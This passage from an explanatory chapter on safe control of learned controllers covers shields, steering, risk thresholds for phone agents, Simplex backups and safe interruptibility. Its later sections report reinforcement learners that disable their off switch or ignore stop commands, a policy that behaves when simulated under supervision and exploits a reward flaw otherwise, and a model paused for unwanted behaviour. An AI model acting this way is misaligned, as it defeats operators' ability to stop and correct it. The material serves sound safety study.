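The first stage applies rules that a program can check by calculation. Each rule pairs a test for a violation with a formula that repairs it. Suppose the assigned shares are 0.80 for video, 0.12 for sensors and 0.18 for urgent messages. These add up to 1.10 instead of 1, so a rule divides each by 1.10 to get 0.73, 0.11 and 0.16. Other rules keep each share within its limits or round it to a permitted value.

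The second stage handles violations that depend on how the network develops, such as a delay that builds up over several steps. A small neural network estimates the risk that the corrected action will lead to such a violation. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, DeRAN searches a store of past decisions after which the network met its service targets for a set number of steps. It replays the decision made in the most similar situation, measured by the distance between the concept values then and now. Because a decision enters the store only after several good steps, this method is less short-sighted than choosing the action with the highest immediate reward.

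The distance measure can pick the less suitable case. In another invented example, the present values are 0.7 for video demand, 0.8 for urgent stress, 0.6 for load and 0.5 for channel quality. One stored case differs only in urgent stress, which was 0.7, and another differs only in video demand, which was 0.5. DeRAN replays the first because its distance is 0.1 instead of 0.2. The engineer would probably prefer the second, because the first decision worked when the urgent slice was under less stress. DeRAN also sets no maximum distance, so in a completely new situation it still replays the nearest case, however different.

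The developers measured each stage's contribution on their indoor 5G network by removing it. The table shows the results for dividing blocks, with reward given as a share of the neural controller's reward.

| Version | Reward | Users below throughput target | Users above delay target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural controller | 100% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| DeRAN with both stages | 78% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
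| Without rule-based correction | 76% | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| Without replay of safe decisions | 75% | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Without either stage | 62% | 17.6% | 15.8% |

The two stages prevent somewhat different failures. Removing the rules hurts throughput most, while removing the replay mostly hurts delay. Removing either one lowers the reward only slightly, so an engineer should monitor violations separately. When moving phones between cells, the replay cut 99th-percentile delay from 265 to 135 milliseconds, mainly by preventing the formulas from sending a phone back and forth between two cells.

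DeRAN with both stages missed fewer targets than the neural controller it imitates, but the neural controller ran without these corrections, and the developers did not report how it would perform with them. With the corrections, it might also miss fewer targets while keeping its higher reward. An engineer who cares mainly about service quality would then have less reason to replace it with formulas.

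In the same experiments, the developers built a controller from SymbXRL's graph and had it divide the blocks without the original controller. It reached 73% of the neural controller's median reward, and a decision tree built with Metis reached 51%. A rival team built these versions of both tools, and SymbXRL's steering normally works alongside the controller. Still, the results suggest that the graph works better as a source of occasional substitute actions than as a complete policy.

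### Steering a robot with a sketch

A network tool has to find alternatives in its records, but many recent robot controllers can produce new ones on demand. A *generative policy* turns random numbers, called noise, into a short sequence of movements. Different noise gives different movements, so the same policy might reach around an obstacle on the left or on the right. In a *diffusion policy*, a neural network refines the noise in many small steps, and each step is a chance to influence the outcome.

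Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *RoboPrompt* that *Inference-Time Policy Steering*, a method from 2024, uses visual guidance from a person to bias a diffusion policy's sampling and needs no further training. They point out that it can favour only movements the policy might have produced anyway, which is a problem when the robot has to recover from a failure that wasn't in its training data.

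RoboPrompt lets a person draw a path on the camera image, mark a target point or give a rough direction. A separate model, trained on 500 recordings of robot movements, turns this input into a draft $a_{\text{draft}}$ of the full movement. The system then mixes the draft with noise $\epsilon$,

$$z = (1-\gamma)\,a_{\text{draft}} + \gamma\,\epsilon$$

and lets the robot's original policy remove the noise. At $\gamma = 0$ the robot follows the draft exactly, and at $\gamma = 1$ the policy ignores it. RoboPrompt starts with a low value and raises it with each new sequence of movements, so the person's input dominates at first and the policy gradually regains control. In practice, even a little noise let the policy change the draft a great deal, so Zou and colleagues added a step that makes the transition more gradual.

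They tested the system with a robot arm that places bread in a pot, the left toaster or the right toaster. The training examples for all three targets had the same text instruction, so the policies could not use it to determine which target the person wanted. The table gives average task progress for three base policies.

| Base policy | Unsteered | Steered to left toaster | Steered to right toaster | Steered to pot | Inputs the robot followed |
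|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 59.6% | 77.5% | 72.4% | 89.8% | 99.4% |
| Diffusion Policy | 46.5% | 71.3% | 64.8% | 58.0% | 97.1% |
| FastWAM | 46.2% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 52.3% | 100% |

Steering helped in every case, though a person had to intervene two to five times per trial on average. The last column shows whether the robot moved in the direction the person indicated. With FastWAM it always did, but task progress was between 52% and 62%. The robot can follow every instruction and still drop the bread, so an evaluation that measures only whether it follows instructions would miss most of the failures.

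Zou and colleagues also asked six people to steer the robot after a five-minute introduction. These beginners made about as much progress as experienced users but intervened more often, because the experienced users could anticipate and prevent failures. The sample is small, but it is direct evidence that people can use the interface. Neither EXPLORA nor SymbXRL provides such evidence.

### When guidance pushes too hard

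A person doesn't need to be present if a program can calculate how badly a movement violates a constraint. *Gradient guidance* uses that calculation to push the movement away from the violation at each refinement step. The strength of the push is hard to choose because weak guidance leaves the robot on its original course, while strong guidance can make the policy fail at the task by forcing the robot into movements unlike any in its training.

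Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, propose changing the noise instead. Their method, INSPO, works with policies that turn noise into movements in a single step. It starts with several noise samples, calculates the movement each would produce, and adjusts the noise to reduce the violation. A penalty,

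$$\left(\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{\dim(x)} - 1\right)^2$$

keeps the noise $x$ about as large as the noise the policy received in training. INSPO never edits the movement itself, so the result is always something the policy can produce. If several samples satisfy the constraints, it chooses the one it had to change least.

One test used a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The researchers added two obstacles, which were absent from the policies' training, in 50 random arrangements. The score measures how well the block covers the target, and any collision sets it to zero.

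| Method | Score | Runs with a collision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy, unsteered | 15.1 | 76% | 0.01 |
| Best of 32 random samples | 28.8 | 54% | 0.01 |
| Direct correction of the movement | 46.6 | 28% | 0.01 |
| Gradient guidance, weak | 29.0 | 66% | 0.09 |
| Gradient guidance, ten times stronger | 64.3 | 6% | 0.09 |
| Gradient guidance, a hundred times stronger | 40.5 | 52% | 0.09 |
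| INSPO with 32 samples | 69.3 | 0% | 0.03 |

The strongest guidance caused collisions in half the runs, almost as many as the weakest, even though its only purpose was to avoid them. With 100 refinement steps instead of 10, it did much better, scoring 64.0 with collisions in 8% of runs, but each decision took 0.89 seconds. An operator who responds to a violation by increasing the guidance could therefore make matters worse.

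Choosing the best of 32 samples helped little, because often none avoided the obstacles. EXPLORA and SymbXRL have the same limit when they choose among recorded actions. Direct correction did better, but it tended to place movements at the edge of an obstacle, so small errors in carrying them out still led to collisions. It also disturbed the precise contact needed to push the block. A shield that projects an action onto the nearest permitted one could cause both problems in a physical system.

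INSPO's advantage depended on the task. When a robot arm had to carry a can upright past a moving obstacle, INSPO with 32 samples and direct correction both succeeded in 90% of runs, but direct correction broke a constraint in 8% of runs and INSPO in none. In ten tasks with a large general-purpose policy, INSPO succeeded in 80% to 90% of runs and direct correction in 60% to 64%. On a real arm lifting a block, INSPO succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and collided in the other two, while the unsteered policy succeeded in 2. Ten trials are too few for a precise estimate, but the collisions show that a robot may still break a constraint that its plan satisfies. Chen and colleagues attribute this to tracking errors. They also note that INSPO cannot produce behaviour far outside the policy's training, so a robot needs some other safeguard when the policy cannot generate an acceptable movement.

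### Costs in order of priority

Steering towards several goals at once raises the same difficulty as the conflicting intents for the 50 blocks, because a weighted sum lets enough of one good outweigh another. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that should keep off lawns but must never attempt a kerb it can't climb. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each metre of lawn and 10 for a kerb. The weighted sum correctly favours crossing 5 metres of lawn over attempting the kerb, but with 15 metres of lawn it favours the kerb. Raising the kerb penalty only increases the length of lawn at which this happens.

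Their method treats the costs in strict order. Let $g$ be the cost of infeasible terrain and $f$ the cost of crossing lawns. The method moves the planned path against the direction

$$d = \nabla f + \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(\frac{\phi - \langle \nabla f, \nabla g\rangle}{\lVert \nabla g\rVert^2},\ 0\right)$$

where $\nabla f$ and $\nabla g$ are the directions in which each cost rises fastest and $\phi$ is the rate at which $g$ must fall. If avoiding the lawn already reduces $g$ fast enough, $\lambda$ is zero and the method simply avoids the lawn. Suppose instead that $\nabla g = (1, 0)$, $\nabla f = (-1, 2)$ and $\phi = 0.5$. Moving against $\nabla f$ alone would raise $g$. The formula gives $\lambda = 1.5$ and $d = (0.5, 2)$, and a small step against $d$ lowers both costs. The weight thus adjusts itself at every step, although the guarantee is only approximate because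 it assumes small steps.

The policy produces several candidate paths, and the method chooses among them in the same order. It keeps the paths with close to the lowest terrain cost, then narrows these to the ones with close to the lowest lawn cost, and then to the ones that make the most progress. An engineer could choose among recorded splits in the same way, comparing them first on the urgent queue, then on the sensors and finally on video.

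In one illustrated run, steering reduced the distance travelled on grass from 28.3 metres to zero. On a simulated benchmark of 60 deliveries, Jia and How report that steering completed more deliveries than the unsteered policy and followed preferences much better than tuned weighted sums did. In a set of robot-arm tasks where the penalties stayed on similar scales, a well-tuned fixed weight did just as well. Strict order is therefore most useful when penalties vary greatly in size between cases, as when a match fills a stadium.

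This selection rule always returns a path, because it compares candidates with the best one available. If every path crosses a kerb the robot cannot climb, the rule still picks the path with the lowest terrain cost, and the robot sets off. To prevent this, the system needs an absolute limit on terrain cost and a fallback action for when no path meets it.

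## Stopping the controller and handing control to a person or a backup

When a shield or a steering algorithm has no acceptable actions left, a person or another system has to decide instead of the learned controller. The mildest intervention is to hold a single action until a person approves it. The engineer can also stop the controller and either run the network herself or let a backup run it. All of these options take time, and the network keeps changing in the meantime.

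### Setting the threshold for asking

A person can't approve every action of a busy controller, so a program has to choose which ones to ask about. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program for software agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian takes the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends asking the user to confirm, sending the agent back to reconsider, or aborting.

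The score applies to the specific action because the same screen may contain both "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer". CORA also fixes the user's goal at the start and treats on-screen text as evidence, so a pop-up cannot give the agent new instructions. At a threshold of 0.7, harmful actions went ahead in 1.30% of steps with this protection and 5.58% without it.

A score of 0.3 need not mean a 30% chance of harm, so a user has no good way to choose the threshold directly. She chooses a *harm budget* $\alpha$ instead, and CORA calculates the threshold from $n$ example steps already labelled as harmful or harmless:

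$$\hat\tau = \sup\left\{\tau : \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \le \tau] + 1\right) \le \alpha\right\}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of step $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the step was harmful and 0 if not. The sum counts the harmful steps that a threshold $\tau$ would have let through, and the extra 1 allows for the next step being harmful too. With 999 examples and a budget of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful steps. With fewer than 99 examples, no threshold meets that budget.

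If new steps come from the same mix as the examples, the expected share of steps that are harmful and go ahead automatically is at most $\alpha$. This is a share of all proposed steps, including those CORA holds back. If $\alpha$ is 1% and CORA holds back half the steps, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful. The limit also applies to each step, so a task of 100 steps could include one harmful action on average. The mix changes when people use different apps. Feng and colleagues reweight the examples to allow for this, but they do not claim that reweighting fully restores the guarantee.

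Their tests show what a generous budget buys:

| Threshold | Steps executed automatically | Steps sent to the Diagnostician | Steps both harmful and executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.77% | 14.23% | 0.56% |
| 0.9 | 89.02% | 10.98% | 1.86% |
| 0.952 (calculated from a 5% budget) | 89.95% | 10.05% | 2.42% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to the calculated value avoids about 42 interruptions per 1,000 steps but lets through about 19 more harmful actions, so more than two in five of the extra actions are harmful. The calculated threshold stayed within the 5% budget here, but most users would probably prefer 0.5. In another test, the calculated threshold led to harm in 5.67% of steps, which is over the budget. More steps went ahead in that test, so the Diagnostician may have released actions that the Guardian had held back, and the guarantee does not cover those.

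On 150 tasks designed to provoke harm, the phone agent took harmful actions in 3.58% of steps without CORA and 4.37% with it. CORA's "goal achievement rate" rose from 44% to 80%, but this is only the share of steps executed, whether or not the user got what she wanted. The agent completed 8 of 20 harmless tasks with CORA and 6 without, which is a better sign, although the sample is tiny. False alarms varied widely between tests. CORA sent 0.42% of steps to the Diagnostician on a set of harmless tasks, but it flagged 54% of the safe cases on a public benchmark called MobileRisk, where it caught 76% of the risky ones.

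Even the lower figure would be a burden on the engineer's network. At 7,200 decisions an hour, 0.42% is 30 requests an hour, and 10% is 720, or one every five seconds. Someone who gets that many requests may well start approving them without reading them.

### When every car asks at once

A car that waits at a junction for a person's answer holds up other traffic, whereas a phone can stay on a payment screen until its owner returns. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed answers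 added to the congestion.

In a timeline it later gave California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, the company began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the cars. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help.

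After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. The count includes stops caused by congestion and by other drivers, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for an assistant. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative had declined to give the regulator this count three weeks earlier, citing trade secrets.

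Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This can work on an ordinary day, when cars request help rarely and at different times. In an invented example, 20 assistants take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, cars get an answer almost immediately, but if 50 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, a new request has 300 ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes. A power cut makes many cars uncertain at the same time, so the average number of requests is a poor guide to how many assistants a company needs.

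Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This replaces many small approvals with one decision about the whole area. It should prevent most of the backlog, but a mistake in that decision would affect every car there.

According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre for technology law, some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free particular cars first. An assistant who handles each car separately cannot work out that order, so answering faster would not have solved the whole problem.

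Waymo's remote assistants give advice that the car's software can reject; they do not drive the cars. Seven companies told US Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. None of the seven disclosed how often their assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number, outsiders cannot judge how much the cars depend on people or how large a surge in requests for help the staff could handle.

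### A backup that can still recover

A system that waits for a person needs a safe way to act in the meantime. In the *Simplex architecture*, a verified backup controller provides one. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains the design, which combines a learned controller with the backup and a switch. The learned controller can be as complicated as its developers like, because the proof of safety covers only the backup and the switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to testing and verification, since neither can guarantee that a system will behave only in ways its developers anticipated.

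The backup can keep the system safe only if it takes over in time. The states from which it can do so form its *recoverable region* $R$. Let $\beta(s)$ be the backup's action in state $s$, $f(s,a)$ the state that follows action $a$, and $U$ the set of unsafe states. Then $R$ is the largest set for which

$$s \in R \Rightarrow f(s, \beta(s)) \in R \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \cap U = \emptyset$$

The switch hands control to the backup when the learned controller's proposed action would take the system out of $R$ within one step.

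The recoverable region resembles the winning region of the shield for the water tank, but it is usually smaller. A state is in the winning region if some sequence of actions can keep the system safe from there, but it is in the recoverable region only if the backup can. If a car's backup can only brake, the recoverable region excludes states in which only swerving would avoid a collision. In return, engineers have to analyse only one simple controller.

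For a backup that brakes at a constant rate $a$, the stopping distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/(2a)$. At 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², this is 40 metres. The switch to the backup must happen further from the obstacle than that, because the car keeps moving between checks. Suppose the switch checks every half-second and the learned controller may accelerate at 2 m/s². By the next check, the car may have covered 10.25 metres and reached 21 m/s, from which it needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act at about 54 metres. If it checks every tenth of a second, 43 metres is enough.

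Phan and colleagues list several ways to build in this margin. The simplest is to shrink the region by the most the state can change in one step, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) also describes. If the urgent queue can grow by at most 4 kB per second, a switch that checks every half-second needs a margin of 2 kB. This takes very little computation, but it assumes the worst possible change at every step, so the backup often takes over unnecessarily. If the model is deterministic, simulating the proposed action for one step is more precise. Otherwise, the switch can calculate every state that might follow and check whether any lies outside the region.

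Other designs do more of their computation while the system is running. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes switches that try to extend the recoverable region when the state predicted one step ahead falls outside it, and others that check whole sequences of commands and use a stored safe sequence if time runs out. These designs can give the learned controller more freedom than a fixed margin, but they need enough computing power to finish within the control period.

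All these methods depend on assumptions about the backup. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², stopping takes 80 metres, and a region calculated for 5 m/s² includes states in which the car will crash. The backup also fails if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the learned controller.

### When a person is too late

A person who needs 1.5 seconds to react adds 30 metres to the car's stopping distance, for a total of 70 metres. The table compares this with other cases at the same speed and braking. The reaction times are assumptions.

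| Who brakes | Delay | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic backup | 0.1 s | 2 m | 42 m |
| Alert driver in the car | 1.5 s | 30 m | 70 m |
| Equally alert driver at a remote desk | 2.0 s | 40 m | 80 m |
| Driver who first has to work out what is happening | 5.0 s | 100 m | 140 m |

The remote driver's extra half-second is twice the 250-millisecond median one-way delay that Waymo reports for its centres abroad. A half-second delay is acceptable when advising a stationary car, but a moving car could travel 10 metres in that time.

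Suppose an obstacle comes into view 60 metres ahead. The automatic backup stops the car 18 metres short of it. The alert driver in the car covers 30 metres before braking and then has only 30 left, so she hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. A person can be the last defence only if the available distance $d$ satisfies

$$d > v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $t_r$ is her reaction time. Improving the alarm or the display can shorten $t_r$, but it can't bring a person's reaction close to a tenth of a second.

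The same reasoning applies to the network, with the size of the urgent queue in place of distance. If the queue holds 8 kB and grows by 2 kB per second, it reaches the 20 kB limit in six seconds. An engineer who needs a minute to understand the situation would have to start when the queue was 120 kB below the limit, which is impossible because the limit is only 20 kB. She can still handle problems that develop over many minutes, such as a slow decline in reception. For faster problems, the backup should first bring the network into a stable state, and then she should take over.

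### What to hand over, and in what state

When the engineer takes over, she needs to know what triggered the switch, what the backup is doing now and how long it can continue. A useful message might read: "Urgent queue passed 18 kB at 19:42. Backup is holding 20 / 8 / 22. Video will miss its target within ten minutes." The message should also state who is in control. Otherwise she may think the backup is still running the network after it has stopped. It is safer for the backup to continue until she confirms that she has taken over.

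The operator may also be looking elsewhere. In the mobile-robot experiment by Panagopoulos and colleagues, the program used a webcam to estimate whether the operator was attending to the control screen. If she looked away while the robot was moving, the program took over steering, or kept it if it was already in control. If she was steering by hand to explore a place of interest, it left her in control. Most participants avoided collisions under these rules. Head direction is only a rough sign of attention, since a person can stare at a screen while thinking about something else.

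The choice of a safe state deserves as much care as the message. Stopping is often safe for a single car, but in San Francisco stopped cars obstructed traffic and, in what Waymo's representative called a "small number of instances", emergency vehicles. Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, which is a better state because other people can get past. The best state also depends on how long the system has to stay in it. The engineer's network can keep its previous split for a few seconds in almost any traffic, but by half-time at the match that split may be a bad choice.

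Cooling plants are an easier case. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (DeepMind, 2018) describes a learned controller that sends new settings to the cooling plants in Google's data centres every five minutes. Each plant's own control system checks the settings against limits set by the staff, who can leave automatic mode at any time and return the plant to the rules and heuristics it used before. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes later trials in which staff at other facilities could also set limits and take back control. Both accounts come from the systems' developers. Staff know the backup because it used to run the plant, and five minutes between decisions gives them a realistic chance to step in. The engineer could likewise keep the network's old fixed split as her backup.

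### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. Phan and colleagues point out that this can prevent the system from finishing its job. But if the learned controller returns as soon as the immediate danger passes, it may cause the same problem again. With a single switching point at 18 kB, an urgent queue that fluctuates between 17 and 19 kB could make control switch between the two every half-second. Rapid switching can destabilise a system even when each controller would be stable by itself.

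Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, prevent this with a *dwell time* $T_d$, a minimum period under the backup. Their delivery robot has to stay within a metre of its path on a pavement two metres wide. If the backup took over at time $t_b$, the learned controller may return only when

$$x' \in X_{\text{safe}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t \ge t_b + T_d$$

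where $x'$ is the state predicted to follow its next action and $X_{\text{safe}}$ is the region in which the backup can keep the robot both stable and on the pavement. The dwell time delays only the learned controller's return. It never delays the switch to the backup.

A fixed waiting time doesn't account for what the learned controller will do next. Phan and colleagues instead simulate the learned controller for a number of steps and let it return only if none of its actions would trigger the switch again. Their simpler alternative is to wait until the system is a certain distance away from the states that trigger the switch. The published formula for this alternative uses the largest distance to those states, but according to the explanation it should use the smallest. With the largest distance, the condition would almost always hold.

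The engineer could hand over to the backup when the urgent queue reaches 18 kB, and allow the controller back when the queue has stayed below 10 kB for 30 seconds and a simulation of the next minute shows no new alarm. Meanwhile, the controller can keep making proposals that nobody carries out. If it still proposes eight blocks for urgent messages in the middle of the match, she knows it isn't ready.

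Restarting the controller automatically makes sense when an automatic switch stopped it because of a temporary condition. If the engineer stopped it herself, perhaps because she had heard about the hospital's alarm test, the program can't determine from the queue whether her reason still applies. Only she, or someone with at least her authority, should then be able to restart it. Some laws require a stop control, but it does little good if the controller can restart itself.

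### Pausing when no single action looks wrong

A backup can take over only after something has detected a problem, and detection is often the weakest part. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a separate control layer for robots that checks actions beforehand, monitors them as they run, and can undo them or call a person. In 1,000 simulated trials, it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action that had already passed the check, the robot still continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. These results suggest that recognising a bad proposal is much easier than noticing that a permitted action has started to go wrong. Some physical actions, such as dropping a glass, also cannot be undone.

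Software agents that work for hours or days raise a similar problem, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to such a model after it behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not revealed. A threshold like CORA's, which judges one proposed action at a time, could miss this kind of behaviour. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who can inspect what the model has done and let it continue if the alarm was false.

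Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The company assessed its own safeguards and gave no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable the monitor is or how often it interrupts people unnecessarily.

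The case also shows why permission to restart may need two levels. A user can judge whether an alarm in her own session was false, but she cannot tell whether the model is doing the same thing in other people's sessions. OpenAI left the decision about a single session to its user and kept the decision about access to the model for itself. A network operator could likewise let the engineer on duty resume the controller after a false alarm at one base station, but require someone who sees the whole network to approve a restart after similar alarms at several.

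## How a controller that keeps learning should treat overrides

A controller that has finished training resumes after a stop with the same policy it had before. One that keeps training on live traffic may resume with a different policy, because its training data now include the override. It may learn to avoid the situations in which the engineer steps in, even if it does useful work there. It may also wrongly credit its own proposal with a result produced by the action the engineer chose instead.

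### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the controller proposes 38, 4 and 8 blocks, the engineer substitutes 30, 5 and 15, and the urgent queue stays short. Under the urgent-first weights, her split earns a reward of 0.02, whereas the controller's would have earned −0.45. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four ways to record such a step in the training data. The penalty of 0.5 in the table is invented.

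| Method | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 38 / 4 / 8 | 0.02 |
| Proposal with penalty | 38 / 4 / 8 | −0.48 |
| Executed action | 30 / 5 / 15 | 0.02 |
| Both | One record for each split | −0.48 and 0.02 |

Recording only the proposal teaches the controller that eight blocks keep the queue short. This does little harm while someone keeps replacing the proposal, but once they stop, the controller will carry out a split whose real effect it has never observed. Recording the executed action is accurate but doesn't suit every learning algorithm. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that somebody else chose, while *on-policy* algorithms are designed to learn from actions chosen by the controller's current policy.

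Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms with ten runs of each. On average, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action helped when the safety program substituted the nearest safe action, but lowered performance when it substituted a random safe one. These averages combine on-policy and off-policy algorithms, so they don't show which method suits each type.

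The penalty probably worked well because the safety program judged every action by the same rule, so the controller could avoid the penalty only by proposing safe actions. An engineer is less consistent, so a controller that loses reward whenever she overrides it can increase its reward by making better proposals, but also by drifting towards bad ones that she rarely notices.

### Learning as if no stop will come again

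Being stopped can distort what a controller learns even when the stop carries no penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. With the paper's rewards multiplied by ten, sorting earns 6 and fetching earns 10. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so the trip earns 0. Going outside therefore earns 5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot may learn to stay indoors even though its owner would rather it fetched boxes.

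Whether it does depends on the update rule. Many algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move this estimate part of the way towards a target. Two common algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, use different targets:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\,Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action the robot takes there. Q-learning uses the best action $b$ in $s'$, whether or not the robot takes it.

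Going outside earns nothing by itself, and we can ignore discounting. Once outside, the robot either carries a box, worth 10, or shuts down, worth 0. Sarsa's target is 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so its estimate for going outside settles near 5, below the 6 for sorting. Q-learning's target stays at 10, because carrying a box is still the best available action even when the person prevents it. A robot trained with Q-learning therefore keeps going outside, and the person still brings it in on rainy days.

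This works only if the log records the action the robot executed. If the log shows "carry a box" on days when the robot shut down, Q-learning estimates that carrying a box is worth 5, and the distortion returns.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it converges to the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains the property if the $a'$ in its update target is drawn from the robot's own policy instead of being the action the robot was forced to take.

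The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The learning rate must shrink, but slowly enough for learning to continue. The policy must settle on the actions with the highest estimates, yet the robot must try every action in every state infinitely often. Frequent stops conflict with this last condition, since a robot that always shuts down in the rain never observes the rewards it could have received there.

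Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore some stop commands. In one of their schedules, the probability of obeying at step $t$ is

$$\theta_t = 1 - \frac{c}{\log t}$$

with a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. At $c = 1$, a controller that decides twice a second would ignore 11% of stop commands after an hour and nearly 6% after a year. A smaller constant makes ignored commands rarer but also gives the learner less of the experience it needs. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) likewise points out that the method depends on a slow enough schedule. No engineer would accept a stop button that fails one time in nine. She could insist that every stop takes effect and let the controller gain the missing experience in a simulator, but then the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

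It is simpler to delete the interrupted steps from the data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to introduce a bias. If the engineer stops the controller whenever a burst of traffic hits the urgent slice, deletion leaves only the evenings when eight blocks were enough. With several learners, however, deletion can be necessary, because stopping one changes what the others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that conditions that guarantee safe interruptibility for learners that observe each other's actions are not sufficient for independent learners. Deleting the interrupted steps restores the guarantee, provided the learners can detect the interruptions.

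The theorem applies in the limit of endless learning and does not guarantee how the controller will behave in any particular week. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily get the same property. Scheduled stops are another open problem, because a robot that shuts down every night at two o'clock should finish its work beforehand, not act as if the stop will never come.

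They also assume that the designers got the reward right. If the reward undervalues urgent messages, a safely interruptible controller will keep proposing eight blocks at every match, however often the engineer corrects it.

### Learners that disable the switch

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether a learner ignores overrides or adapts to them depends on which action its update uses. Earlier researchers had suspected that off-policy algorithms ignore overrides and on-policy ones adapt. Langlois and Everitt trained four learners in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might halt the learner on its way to a goal unless the learner first disabled its off switch. In the other, the learner could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking made its later moves partly random.

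| Learner | Next action used in the update | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best available | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, own policy | Drawn from the learner's policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, executed action | The one carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None; only total reward counts | Yes | No |

Every learner got one test right and the other wrong. Those that ignored the supervisor's stops also ignored the damage to their own movements. An engineer can get both right with Q-learning by logging overrides and faults differently. For a human override, the log should contain the executed action, so that the controller doesn't learn to treat the override as part of the task. If a faulty interface sometimes turns 15 blocks into 8, the log should contain the action the controller proposed, so that it learns to allow for the fault.

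In another test, a supervisor simulated each learner before letting it do the real task, and aborted the task if the learner exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation. Doing the real task as intended earned a reward of 2, exploiting the flaw earned 3, and an abort earned −3. Evolution strategies, which try many variations of a policy and keep the ones with the highest total reward, produced a policy that behaved as intended in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept aborting the task. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's behaviour is preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious.

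### The off switch as information

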